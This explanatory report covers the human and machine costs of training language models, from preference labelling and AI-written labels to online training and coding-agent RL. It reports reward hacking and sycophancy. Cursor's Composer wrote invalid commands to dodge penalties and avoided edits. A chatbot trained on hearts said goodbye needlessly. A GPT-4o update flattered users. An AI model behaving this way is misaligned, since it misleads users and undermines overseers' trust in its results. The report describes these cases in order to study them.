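The model trained on all 1,303 single revisions was rated 169 points higher than the one trained on plain comparisons, which means people should prefer it about 73% of the time. A model trained on only 277 revisions did almost as well. The revision pairs were probably more useful because one version fixed a specific fault in the other, whereas two independently written answers can each be better in some ways.

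These ratings are uncertain because they come from only 263 comparisons by four people. The advantage over plain comparisons is just large enough to be statistically significant. CH-Wang and colleagues tested only a small model, with 8 billion parameters, and don't know whether the method would improve the most capable models.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured a much shorter time. Professional annotators chose between two replies in conversations from Anthropic's data, or called them equal. They took an average of 56 seconds to judge harmlessness and 57 to judge helpfulness. In a separate session, they watched a replay of their work and explained their reasons aloud, which took another 309 seconds for harmlessness and 275 for helpfulness.

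The times for plain judgments differ by a factor of seven, mainly because the tasks were different. He and colleagues used conversations of three to five turns, with no document to consult. They also removed any pause longer than 30 seconds, which may have excluded some reading time as well as breaks. CH-Wang and colleagues removed unusually slow items but left the pauses in the rest.

The time needed to give reasons also depends on when annotators give them. CH-Wang's annotators marked problems as they noticed them while reading. The annotators in He's study had to go back over a finished judgment and describe how they had understood the conversation, assessed the replies and made their choice. Developers can therefore collect reasons much faster during the first reading, though a highlight and a few ticked boxes contain less detail than five minutes of speech.

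### Labels written by models

At $30 an hour, a 57-second human judgment costs about 48 cents and a 419-second one costs $3.49. A language model that reads 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to make a judgment costs about one cent at $3 per million tokens. It takes only seconds, and many copies can work in parallel, so model-written labels can almost eliminate the wait for people between rounds.

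*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced the best-known method. People write a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model to imitate the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt. A language model reads both answers and a principle, then chooses the answer that better fits the principle. The probability it assigns to each answer becomes the label, so a close call can be labeled 55% to 45%. The rest works as in RLHF. This general method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

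Anthropic trained a chat model using about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons generated by a model and about 135,000 helpfulness comparisons made by people. At 56 seconds each, the harmlessness comparisons would have taken people roughly 2,850 hours. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than models trained only on human labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. People still wrote the principles for judging harmlessness, compared responses for helpfulness and evaluated the trained model.

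*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) made a more direct comparison by training one summarisation model on human labels and another on labels from a language model. Human evaluators preferred the model trained on human labels to the model they both started from 73% of the time, and the one trained on model labels 71% of the time. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they chose each about equally often. In a separate dialogue test, they rated 88% of answers harmless with model labels and 76% with human labels. The researchers estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

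These results are strongest for tasks like short summaries, where evaluators can check the answer quickly. The evidence is weaker for specialised work, where the people who evaluate the final model may miss the same mistakes as the labelling model.

### Sending some comparisons to people

A developer can also combine human and model labels through routing, which assigns each comparison to a person or a model. Unlike in active learning, the set of comparisons is fixed in advance.

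In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues collected human and model labels for about 10,000 comparisons. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two, then trained a predictor to estimate how well any new mixture would work. Their router searches for the mixture with the best predicted result. The chosen mixtures produced reward models that scored 7% to 13% higher on a standard test than those trained on only one kind of label. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. A person may add little on a simple prompt and may struggle as much as the model on a very difficult one.

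In *RLTHF* (2025), a model first labels every comparison. A reward model trained on these labels helps find the ones that are probably wrong, people correct them, and the process repeats. On Anthropic's conversations and the Reddit summaries, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. On a dataset the size of Stiennon and colleagues', that would be about 3,900 to 4,500 human labels instead of 64,832.

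Sending only doubtful comparisons to people may save a smaller share of their hours than of their labels, because those comparisons are likely to be harder and slower than average. It also depends on some sign that a label is doubtful. If the labelling model makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model can learn the mistake as a rule, and the mislabelled comparisons may never reach a person.

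### Errors in model labels and human labels

The main objection to model labels is that the trained model inherits the labelling model's errors. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of labels, but more labels from the same model would repeat its consistent errors, and reinforcement learning then rewards responses that exploit them.

Stiennon and colleagues measured one such bias in their reward model. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't know". These reward models had all learned from human labels, so human feedback doesn't prevent this kind of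 error. A language model used as a labeller could have similar biases that no person had approved.

Defenders of model labels can reply that people make consistent mistakes too. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time and often preferred answers that contained broken web links. On the same sample, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. The paper also notes that developers often pay labellers per example, which rewards working fast, and that some workers use chatbots to do their tasks, so a developer who pays for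 human labels may receive model labels.

CH-Wang and colleagues' study offers some support for this reply. A judge based on GPT-4 ranked their seven trained models in almost the same order as the four human evaluators, swapping only two that were nearly tied. But the gap between plain comparisons and single revisions was 253 Elo points with the GPT-4 judge and 169 with the human evaluators. A developer relying on this judge would have picked the right method but might have overestimated its benefit.

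Predicting one person's choices is harder. In a study by He and colleagues, four language models chose between "prefer A", "neutral" and "prefer B". Without any examples of an annotator's earlier choices, the models matched on average 45% of that annotator's judgments about harmlessness and 50% about helpfulness, where random guessing would match 33%. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better.

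Examples with spoken reasons helped. In the best setting that worked on both tasks, one model's accuracy rose from 48% to 58% on harmlessness and from 50% to 56% on helpfulness. But across the study, the simulations didn't reliably beat a rule that always predicts a person's most common answer. They did worst with people who often chose "neutral" or disagreed with other annotators.

Some of that disagreement reflects real differences in what people want, which a single set of model labels would hide, and some is probably inconsistency by individual annotators. He and colleagues didn't ask annotators to judge the same pairs again later, so it isn't clear how often even a perfect judge could match them.

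## Language models updated as feedback arrives

Most of the chat-model projects described so far collected thousands of labels before each round of training. Developers have since shortened this cycle in two ways. Some update the model after every few dozen judgments and choose the questions carefully so that they need fewer judgments. Others train on the reactions of a product's users, which are plentiful and take no paid labelling time.

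### Four training schedules

Asghari and colleagues tested how much feedback a language model needs under four schedules. They began with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that could follow instructions but had not been through RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts, in batches of 64, and asked for one choice between two answers to each prompt.

| Schedule | Model that writes the answers | When training happens | How the two answers are picked |
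|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Original model | Once, after all the choices | At random |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Every 400 batches (25,600 choices) | At random |
| Online | Current model | After every batch | At random from sixteen |
| Information-directed | Current model | After every batch | The pair from sixteen with the most uncertain outcome |

Periodic training restarts from the original model each time and uses all the choices so far. Shorter periods give better results but require full training runs more often, and 200,000 choices would already take about eight runs. Online training avoids these repeated runs by making small adjustments to the existing models.

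In each online step, the current language model writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the system collects a choice between two of the sixteen answers, then adjusts the reward model to fit the 64 choices. The reward model then scores all sixteen answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form an additional training pair. The language model also writes sixteen answers to each of another 64 prompts, for which the reward model alone supplies the training pairs. The language model writes 2,048 answers per step, of which a rater would read 128.

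Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal. For an answer Y paired with another answer Y′, the signal is

p − ½ + ε,

where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would choose Y, and ε is a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. A positive signal makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Without the nudge, an answer with p = 0.7 gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. If ε were 0.01, they would get +0.21 and −0.19. One plausible reason this helps is that pushing an answer down doesn't determine what the model will write instead, and the replacement may be worse. Stopping early or training more slowly also avoided the collapse, but produced a weaker model.

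Information-directed training adds a way to measure the reward model's uncertainty. The researchers attached 100 small networks to the model, each with different random starting values. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for pairs that resemble past choices and to differ for unfamiliar ones. Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs, and the system requests feedback on the pair for which the predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

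With this method, fewer than 20,000 choices produced a model as good as the one offline training produced with 200,000. Annotators took 57 seconds per choice to judge helpfulness in short conversations. At that rate, the method would reduce human time from about 3,170 hours to about 320.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with one million choices matching one billion under offline training. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

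w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where w is the rate at which the simulated rater prefers the trained model to the original, n is the number of choices, and a and b are fitted constants. One billion choices is 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 training prompts could supply, so a small error in b would change the projected gain enormously.

A simulator, not people, made the choices in these experiments. It was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and used that probability to pick one at random. The same simulator then evaluated the finished models, so the tenfold gain shows how quickly a small model can learn a larger model's preferences. Unlike the simulator, real raters differ from each other, get tired and misread answers.

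Earlier evidence on whether selecting questions helps is mixed. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) needed far fewer questions when they chose them by uncertainty, but they updated only the reward model, not the language model. Similar selection rules brought no clear benefit in the Atari experiments or in Ye and Benton's tests. The newer method uses 100 networks and chooses from fresh answers at every step, which may explain its better results, but only a test with human raters could settle this.

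The advantage of updating during data collection has more support. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, found that online methods clearly outperformed offline ones, and that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the gap by itself. Models trained offline became better at telling which of two answers people prefer, but worse at writing good answers. This fits the early Atari finding that labels need to be collected as the policy changes. It is less clear how often developers need to update. In *RLTHF*, where people correct a model's doubtful labels, spreading the human work over several batches helped, but it was uncertain whether more, smaller batches would help further.

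### Raters who must answer between updates

A simulator returns its choices immediately, but human raters would have to finish each batch of 64 comparisons before the next update. The table below assumes that each comparison takes 57 seconds and that the machines need 60 seconds to update both models and generate new answers. Collecting 20,000 comparisons takes 313 batches.

| Raters | Comparisons each per batch | Time per batch | Whole run | Attendance time |
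|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 62 min | 322 hours | 322 hours |
| 8 | 8 | 8.6 min | 45 hours | 359 hours |
| 16 | 4 | 4.8 min | 25 hours | 401 hours |
| 64 | 1 | 2 min | 10 hours | 651 hours |

In every row, the raters spend 317 hours judging in total. With more raters, the run finishes sooner, but more people wait during each update. A pool of 64 raters would spend half its paid time waiting.

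This is still optimistic, because people don't all take the same time, and a batch shared among 64 raters takes as long as the slowest judgment. If the slowest judgment in each batch took three minutes, the run would take 21 hours and attendance time would rise to about 1,340 hours. Offline labelling of 200,000 comparisons takes about 3,170 hours, with no waiting. The online method would then need a tenth of the judgments but more than a third of the paid hours. A smaller pool wastes less time, partly because a slow judgment matters less when each rater makes several per batch.

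People took 419 seconds per comparison when judging long answers about a document. At that rate, with 16 raters, each batch would take 29 minutes, including the update. The run would take about 151 hours, or more than six days of round-the-clock work. Without night shifts, the machines would be idle for most of each day.

Developers can reduce the waiting by having raters judge the next batch while the model trains on the last one, though they will be judging answers from a slightly outdated model. A system can also set a deadline for each batch and add late judgments to a later one. *Trinity-RFT* (2025) presents a software framework for training language models. The framework includes adjustable deadlines because human feedback is usually slower than feedback from a model. It can also prioritize human-checked examples for training while the model continues to produce new ones.

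### Response time as information

People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally, so the time a person takes may indicate how strong the preference is. Labelling software can record this time without adding work for the person.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one option builds up at an average rate u, with random noise. Here u is the strength of the preference. The person chooses the first option when the evidence reaches a threshold a, or the second when it reaches −a. The probability of choosing the first option and the average decision time are

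P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au)) and T = (a/u) tanh(au).

Suppose a is 1. A preference of strength 2 gives a 98.2% chance of choosing the first option, and one of strength 4 gives 99.97%. In 50 choices, a person would pick the second option about once in the weaker case and almost never in the stronger one, so the choices alone hardly distinguish the two strengths. But the average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.25 units, a difference that is easier to detect. If choices count as +1 and −1, dividing the average choice by the average decision time gives an estimate of u/a.

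The researchers fitted this model to people's choices and response times in three existing datasets. They then simulated a learner that had to find each person's favourite option within a fixed amount of that person's time. Using decision times as well as choices consistently reduced the learner's errors.

The results also count against the common practice of asking about near-ties because their outcomes are hard to predict. In the model, a perfect tie takes four times as long to decide as a preference of strength 4. With a fixed amount of human time, the learner that concentrated on close choices did worse than one that didn't. A method that minimises the number of questions can therefore waste human time if it selects slow ones. Asghari and colleagues choose pairs that the reward model is unsure about. A person may still find these pairs easy, but they didn't measure this because their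 simulator doesn't model response time.

Response times are a less reliable sign of how strongly people prefer one option when they compare chatbot answers than when they make simple choices. The psychological model allows a fixed time for taking in the question, but the time needed to read two long answers depends on their length and can run to minutes. People also read at different speeds, and crowdworkers get distracted. A labeller who rushes through a batch to earn more would appear to have strong preferences about everything.

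*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with some of this by comparing response times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers. It uses only the order of the times. If an annotator takes 1.2 seconds over one choice and 2.3 over another, the reward model learns to put a bigger gap between the options in the faster choice. On artificial tasks with simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as standard training to reach the same result. The language-model experiment used agreement between annotators instead of response times, so it doesn't show whether timing works for long text.

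*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) tested the idea on images, which people can take in quickly. For a simple type of reward function, its theoretical analysis found that the error when learning from choices alone grows exponentially as rewards get larger, and that adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows mathematically that a few examples of a new person's choices are not always enough for a reward model to adapt to that person, and that response times can supply the missing information if people behave as the psychological model assumes.

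### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor makes a code editor that learns from its users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor, and they can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day.

Cursor wanted the model to stay silent when a suggestion was unlikely to be useful. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

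0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best if it shows only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The training algorithm needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At the average daily rate, the model would receive 25 to 33 million requests in that time. If Cursor paid people to judge 1% of 25 million requests at 57 seconds each, each update would require about 4,000 hours of work.

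The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. In that case, nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Programmers spend less time reading unwanted suggestions as a result, but this time isn't counted in the training budget.

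### Cursor's Composer agent

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code for programmers. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it for regressions. If the tests go well, Cursor releases the new version. A cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day.

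Cursor compared the updated model with the previous one in a live test. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the main advantage of this training is that it involves real users, who are much harder to simulate than the computer on which the agent runs its commands.

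Here, W in the timing model at the start is the number of users. They respond in parallel, so the time each person spends judging hardly affects the length of a cycle, but the delay before they respond can still matter. Most interactions are short enough for Composer to get feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work alone for hours before anyone looks at the result. Feedback would then arrive less often, though each response would concern a finished piece of work and might be more informative.

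Composer learned to exploit the reward in at least two ways. In one, it wrote invalid tool commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The other problem was that the agent could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, because some of the reward depended on the code it changed. Asking is often sensible, but the reward never made the agent go back to editing, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor's staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

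Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed outside a simulation, because real users want their work done and each trick exposes a fault in the reward. Someone still has to spot the fault, however. Users' reactions replaced paid labelling, but Cursor's staff had to watch how the model's behaviour changed and work out why.

Live feedback also didn't replace synthetic tasks. Cursor used 25 times as many of them for its later Composer 2.5 model as for Composer 2, and it selected or created harder ones as the model improved.

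### What users' reactions leave out

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. Their million training examples included 100,000 with hearts, which would take about 100 million messages to collect at that rate. Real users can also reward the wrong behaviour.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot with users, and each version received at least a million prompts.

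| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version therefore sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and repeated it when the user kept writing. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract this penalty.

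Hearts contained some useful information, since new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in the second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. This shows only that the model predicted hearts well, and a model that accurately predicts people's reactions can still be a poor guide to whether an answer was correct or in their interest.

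OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a larger-scale failure, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among several training changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping this behaviour in check. Users in a small live test had seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The experts had noticed a problem that the user ratings did not show, so in this case another hour of careful testing would probably have helped more than another million ratings.

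The difference lies partly in what each person is doing. A paid labeller has instructions, sees two answers and has time to check them. A chatbot user normally sees one answer, wants to move on and usually leaves no reaction. When a programmer accepts a suggestion, it shows that the code looked useful at the time, but a security flaw in it may go unnoticed for months. Cursor checks whether the code stays in place, which removes some hasty approvals but not mistakes that nobody has noticed. Collecting more reactions reduces random noise but doesn't correct errors that most users share. The model's developer also has less freedom to test doubtful answers, even when the reactions would be informative, because customers would receive those answers.

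Users' written replies contain more information than clicks. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on what people write after an answer, for example when they point out a mistake or repeat an instruction the model ignored. The model can use such a message to improve its answer within the conversation, and the method trains it to give the improved answer without seeing the message. Training on real conversations this way improved performance on standard tests without human labels or a reward model. The model still can't learn from a mistake that the user never mentions.

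A company can also collect considered judgments from staff while they work. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), customer-support staff compare suggested replies, say whether they used them, and note whether the information provided was relevant or incomplete. In a comparison covering about 2,000 cases, labelling during the customer's case rather than afterwards raised agreement about missing information from 63.9% to 76.5%, but made almost no difference to the other judgments. The researchers recommend asking about missing information immediately when the customer can wait briefly, and leaving the other questions until after the reply.

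## Software agents trained with automatic scoring

A coding agent can also learn without users or paid labellers if a program can check its work. A typical training task is to fix a fault in a software project. The agent gets its own copy of the project in a *container*, an isolated software environment with everything the project needs to run. It reads files, edits code and runs commands, often over 30 to 50 turns. A program then runs the project's tests and, in the simplest scheme, scores the attempt 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. No person judges, corrects or resets anything during the run.

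A common training method for such agents, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the results. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two of eight attempts pass, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the task, although the attempts took just as long. A task is useful only while the current model solves it sometimes but not always, so people can't write one fixed set of tasks and use it forever.

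### One training step

In *ROLLART* (2025), Gao, Zhao and colleagues timed the training of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public software projects. Each step used 32 GPUs and a batch of 128 attempts. Over five steps without failures, the average time per step was 366 seconds.

| Part of the step | Share | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 54% | 198 |
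| Training | 23% | 84 |
| Starting environments | 15% | 55 |
| Everything else | 8% | 29 |

Resetting an environment here means downloading a container's files and launching the container. A batch needs many containers at once, so their downloads compete for the same network. Five steps in which some environments failed to respond in time took 513 seconds on average, and resets took 78% of rollout time.

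Failures occurred in about one step in ten. At that rate, the average step takes about 381 seconds, only 4% more than a step without failures. In a later run on more than 3,000 GPUs, long start-up failures occurred in 7 of 60 steps. Gao and colleagues then stored copies of the container files closer to the machines that needed them, and more than 99.99% of resets succeeded. The step timings don't include the hours engineers spent finding and fixing this problem.

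### Generation and environment delay

Rollout includes both the time the model spends writing and the time the environment takes to respond, so a long rollout doesn't necessarily mean a slow environment. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HEDDLE*, separate the two. A batch takes as long as its slowest attempt, and each attempt takes

T_queue + N × t × α + T_tool.

T_queue is the time spent waiting for a GPU, N is the number of tokens, and t is the time per token when the attempt runs alone on the GPU. The factor α is the slowdown from sharing the GPU with other attempts. T_tool is the time the environment spends running commands and tests.

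Suppose the slowest attempt generates 20,000 tokens at 10 milliseconds each, but sharing a GPU makes generation take 1.5 times as long. With 20 seconds of queueing and 60 seconds of tool use, the attempt takes 380 seconds. Instant tools would save 60 seconds, while a GPU of its own would save 100. In the coding runs that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues measured, the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median.

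Adding GPUs helps only up to a point. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench and found that rollout took 81.8% of the time, even with 32 GPUs for rollout and 8 for training. This is closer to the previous result than it looks, since everything except training took 77% of the step there. Going from 16 rollout GPUs to 24 shortened rollout by only 10.3%. The researchers estimate that with unlimited GPUs, rollout would still take 216 seconds and training 164.

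In the timing model, adding parallel environments shortens a round until every attempt has its own environment. After that, the round can't be shorter than a single attempt, because the steps within an attempt have to run in order. Each token depends on the tokens before it, and each command depends on the result of the last one.

This minimum depends heavily on text length. In *Libra*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured rollout and training time as outputs grew from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Rollout time rose 95-fold, from 30 seconds to 2,850, while training time rose 3.9-fold, from 135 seconds to 527. Training took longer than rollout for short outputs but less time for long ones. The tasks were mathematics problems, so the rollout times reflect generating text, not waiting for software tools.

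On software tasks, the same researchers found that the longest 10% of attempts accounted for more than half of rollout time. The environment's responses affected how much the model wrote. One attempt with short tool outputs finished after 8 tool calls and 7,363 tokens. Another, in which commands kept failing, made 46 calls and reached the 40,960-token limit. A badly built environment could therefore waste generation time as well as tool time.

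### Using the waiting time

In *Part II* (2025), a report on the training system ROLL Flash, Lu, Liu and colleagues measured how much time a run saves when its parts stop waiting for each other. They tested this on software tasks and on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

| Training set-up | Software tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts wait for the slowest environment at each turn | 10.22 hours | 13.37 hours |
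| Other attempts continue while one waits | 8.32 hours | 8.44 hours |
| Rollout and training also overlap | 6.09 hours | 5.87 hours |
| The system also starts spare attempts | 5.65 hours | 4.91 hours |

Letting GPUs work on other attempts while one waited for its environment cut the software run from 10.22 to 8.32 hours, so at least 19% of the original run was avoidable waiting. Overlapping rollout with training saved another 2.23 hours. In the last set-up, the system started 153 attempts for every 128 it needed and stopped once it had enough.

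Overlap again means training on slightly outdated attempts, and Lu and colleagues limited the gap to one update in the agent runs. In separate tests on mathematics, models trained with overlap scored about as well as models trained without it, even with larger gaps. Dropping the slowest attempts could leave the model with less practice on tasks that take many turns, which the training times alone wouldn't show.

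### Grading by a model

Tests can't grade everything, and a pass or fail at the end doesn't show which of 50 turns went wrong. A language model can grade attempts in more detail, usually without slowing the run. Gao and colleagues reserved four GPUs for a grading model in one of their software runs, and those GPUs were busy only 7.4% of the time.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, had the grading model read each failed attempt in ALFWorld and mark where the agent achieved, undid or repaired a subgoal, such as picking up the right object. A fixed formula turned these marks into a reward for each turn, so an attempt could earn credit for good early turns even if it failed later. The success rate of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 86.9% to 96.9%.

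The median annotation took 16 seconds, and annotating all 128 attempts in a training step would cost about $0.20. Steps took 340 to 420 seconds with annotation and 270 to 400 without it. When the researchers replaced the outside annotation service with a small model on their own GPU, the step time barely changed, from 512 seconds to 506. They concluded that "annotation is not the bottleneck", since generation took about 75% of the step time.

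That conclusion depends on having enough annotation capacity. In an earlier run, which sent eight requests at a time to a congested service, a step took 1,259 seconds. Even at the normal speed, 116 annotations in groups of eight would take almost four minutes. The number of annotations per step also fell during training, from about 116 to 14, because the agent failed less often.

People still had to check the grader. Six reviewers examined 54 annotations, most chosen because they were likely to be difficult. They judged 63% fully correct, 22% slightly wrong and 15% seriously wrong. With an early version of its instructions, the grader gave almost full credit to 12% of failed attempts in a test set. Revised instructions reduced this to 2%.

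The reward formula needed similar attention. In an experiment that rewarded progress but didn't penalise setbacks, the number of rewarded events per attempt rose from 8.6 to 17.3, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%. As with Cursor's Composer agent, somebody had to notice that a higher score no longer meant more progress toward the real goal.

### If people judged every attempt

If people judged the 128 attempts in Gao and colleagues' step as 64 pairs, the work would take about 7.4 person-hours at 419 seconds per pair, the time people needed to compare long chat answers. The step lasts 366 seconds, so about 73 raters would have to work continuously to keep pace.

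Human raters would also have to judge one batch while the machines produced the next, because a single comparison takes longer than the whole step. If 64 raters each judged one pair and training waited for them, the step would take 785 seconds instead of 366. At $30 an hour, their judging would cost about $223 per step, while running the 32 GPUs for 366 seconds would cost about $6.50 at an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour.

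Raters would take much longer to judge agent logs than chat answers. A log of 20,000 tokens contains roughly 15,000 words, and reading it at 240 words a minute takes just over an hour. If raters read both logs in each of the 64 pairs, a single step would need about 133 person-hours, and keeping pace would take around 1,300 raters. They could save time by reading only the final code changes and running the tests, but their judgments would then depend mostly on the test results.

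### Writing tasks and tests

Automatic scoring moves the human work to an earlier stage. Somebody has to choose a problem, build the environment, describe the task and write tests that accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones. Like preference labeling in batches, this work can be done before the training run, but it can take as many hours as judging.

*AutoGym* (2026), which presents a system for generating tasks, estimates that an expert needs 1 to 1.5 hours to produce a task and that each task costs $500 to $1,000, including quality checks. Lu and colleagues' batches of 128 attempts contained 16 attempts at each of 8 tasks. If every step used eight new tasks, experts would spend 8 to 12 hours per step producing them, more than the 7.4 hours of judging in the example above.

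AutoGym's estimates imply a rate of at least $333 an hour, so the stated hours probably leave out some of the work. At $100 an hour, the same money would pay for 5 to 10 hours per task, or 40 to 80 hours per step.

The expert time needed per step therefore depends heavily on how often developers reuse a task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, assumes five uses over a task's lifetime. Five uses would reduce the expert time to between 1.6 and 2.4 hours per step. On the higher estimate, writing tasks would take 8 to 16 hours per step, which is still longer than quick comparisons but far less than reading every log. In a separate discussion, Mechanize said that a typical run uses each task perhaps a couple of times, since developers don't want to repeat it too often.

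Developers can also have models write the tasks. AutoGym does this for $2 to $5 per task in 15.6 minutes. It defines the state of a simulated cloud-computing account, then calculates the correct answer from that definition. In one task, the agent has to find out how long four databases keep their backups. One database has a misleading label, and the grading criteria require the agent to use the actual setting.

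The paper reports generating tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but most of this speed-up comes from generating 20 tasks at once. Generating a single task takes about a sixth to a quarter of the time an expert needs. The reported cost also excludes a one-time study in which people validated the generated tasks.

Checking generated tasks takes machine time too. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which covers tasks where an agent operates a computer, runs each scorer on two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one where a program has already completed the task. A sound scorer should fail the first and pass the second. This takes about 45 minutes and $0.32 per accepted task. The virtual machines for the whole collection cost about $10,000, which implies about 31,000 tasks. A person spending 45 minutes checking each one would have needed about 23,000 hours.

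An environment can serve many tasks. *CrossEnv* (2026) combined 100 environments to produce 51,566 candidate tasks. Building the environments used about 4,000 tokens per candidate, or just over one cent at $3 per million tokens. This excludes the cost of turning candidates into finished tasks and deciding which to accept.

In a sample of 100 finished tasks, the reference solution always got full marks. On the subsets tested, leaving out a required operation lowered the score, but reordering equivalent queries did not. These checks catch broken scorers, but a scorer that accepts the reference solution could still reject a different correct one. They also don't show whether practising on the tasks makes an agent better at work people need done.

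Elaborate environments can cost much more. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, website replicas used for training often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI bought hundreds to develop ChatGPT Agent. The firm describes the replicas as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models. If one replica supported 500 tasks, close to CrossEnv's average per environment, it would add $40 to the cost of each task.

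### Labelling costs and computing costs

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang compare the total estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the total computing cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the computing total.

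Zhu and Kang also give the examples of SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, and MiniMax-M1, a large reasoning model. For both, they assumed a person would charge about $100 per training example.

| | SkyRL-SQL | MiniMax-M1 |
|---|---|---|
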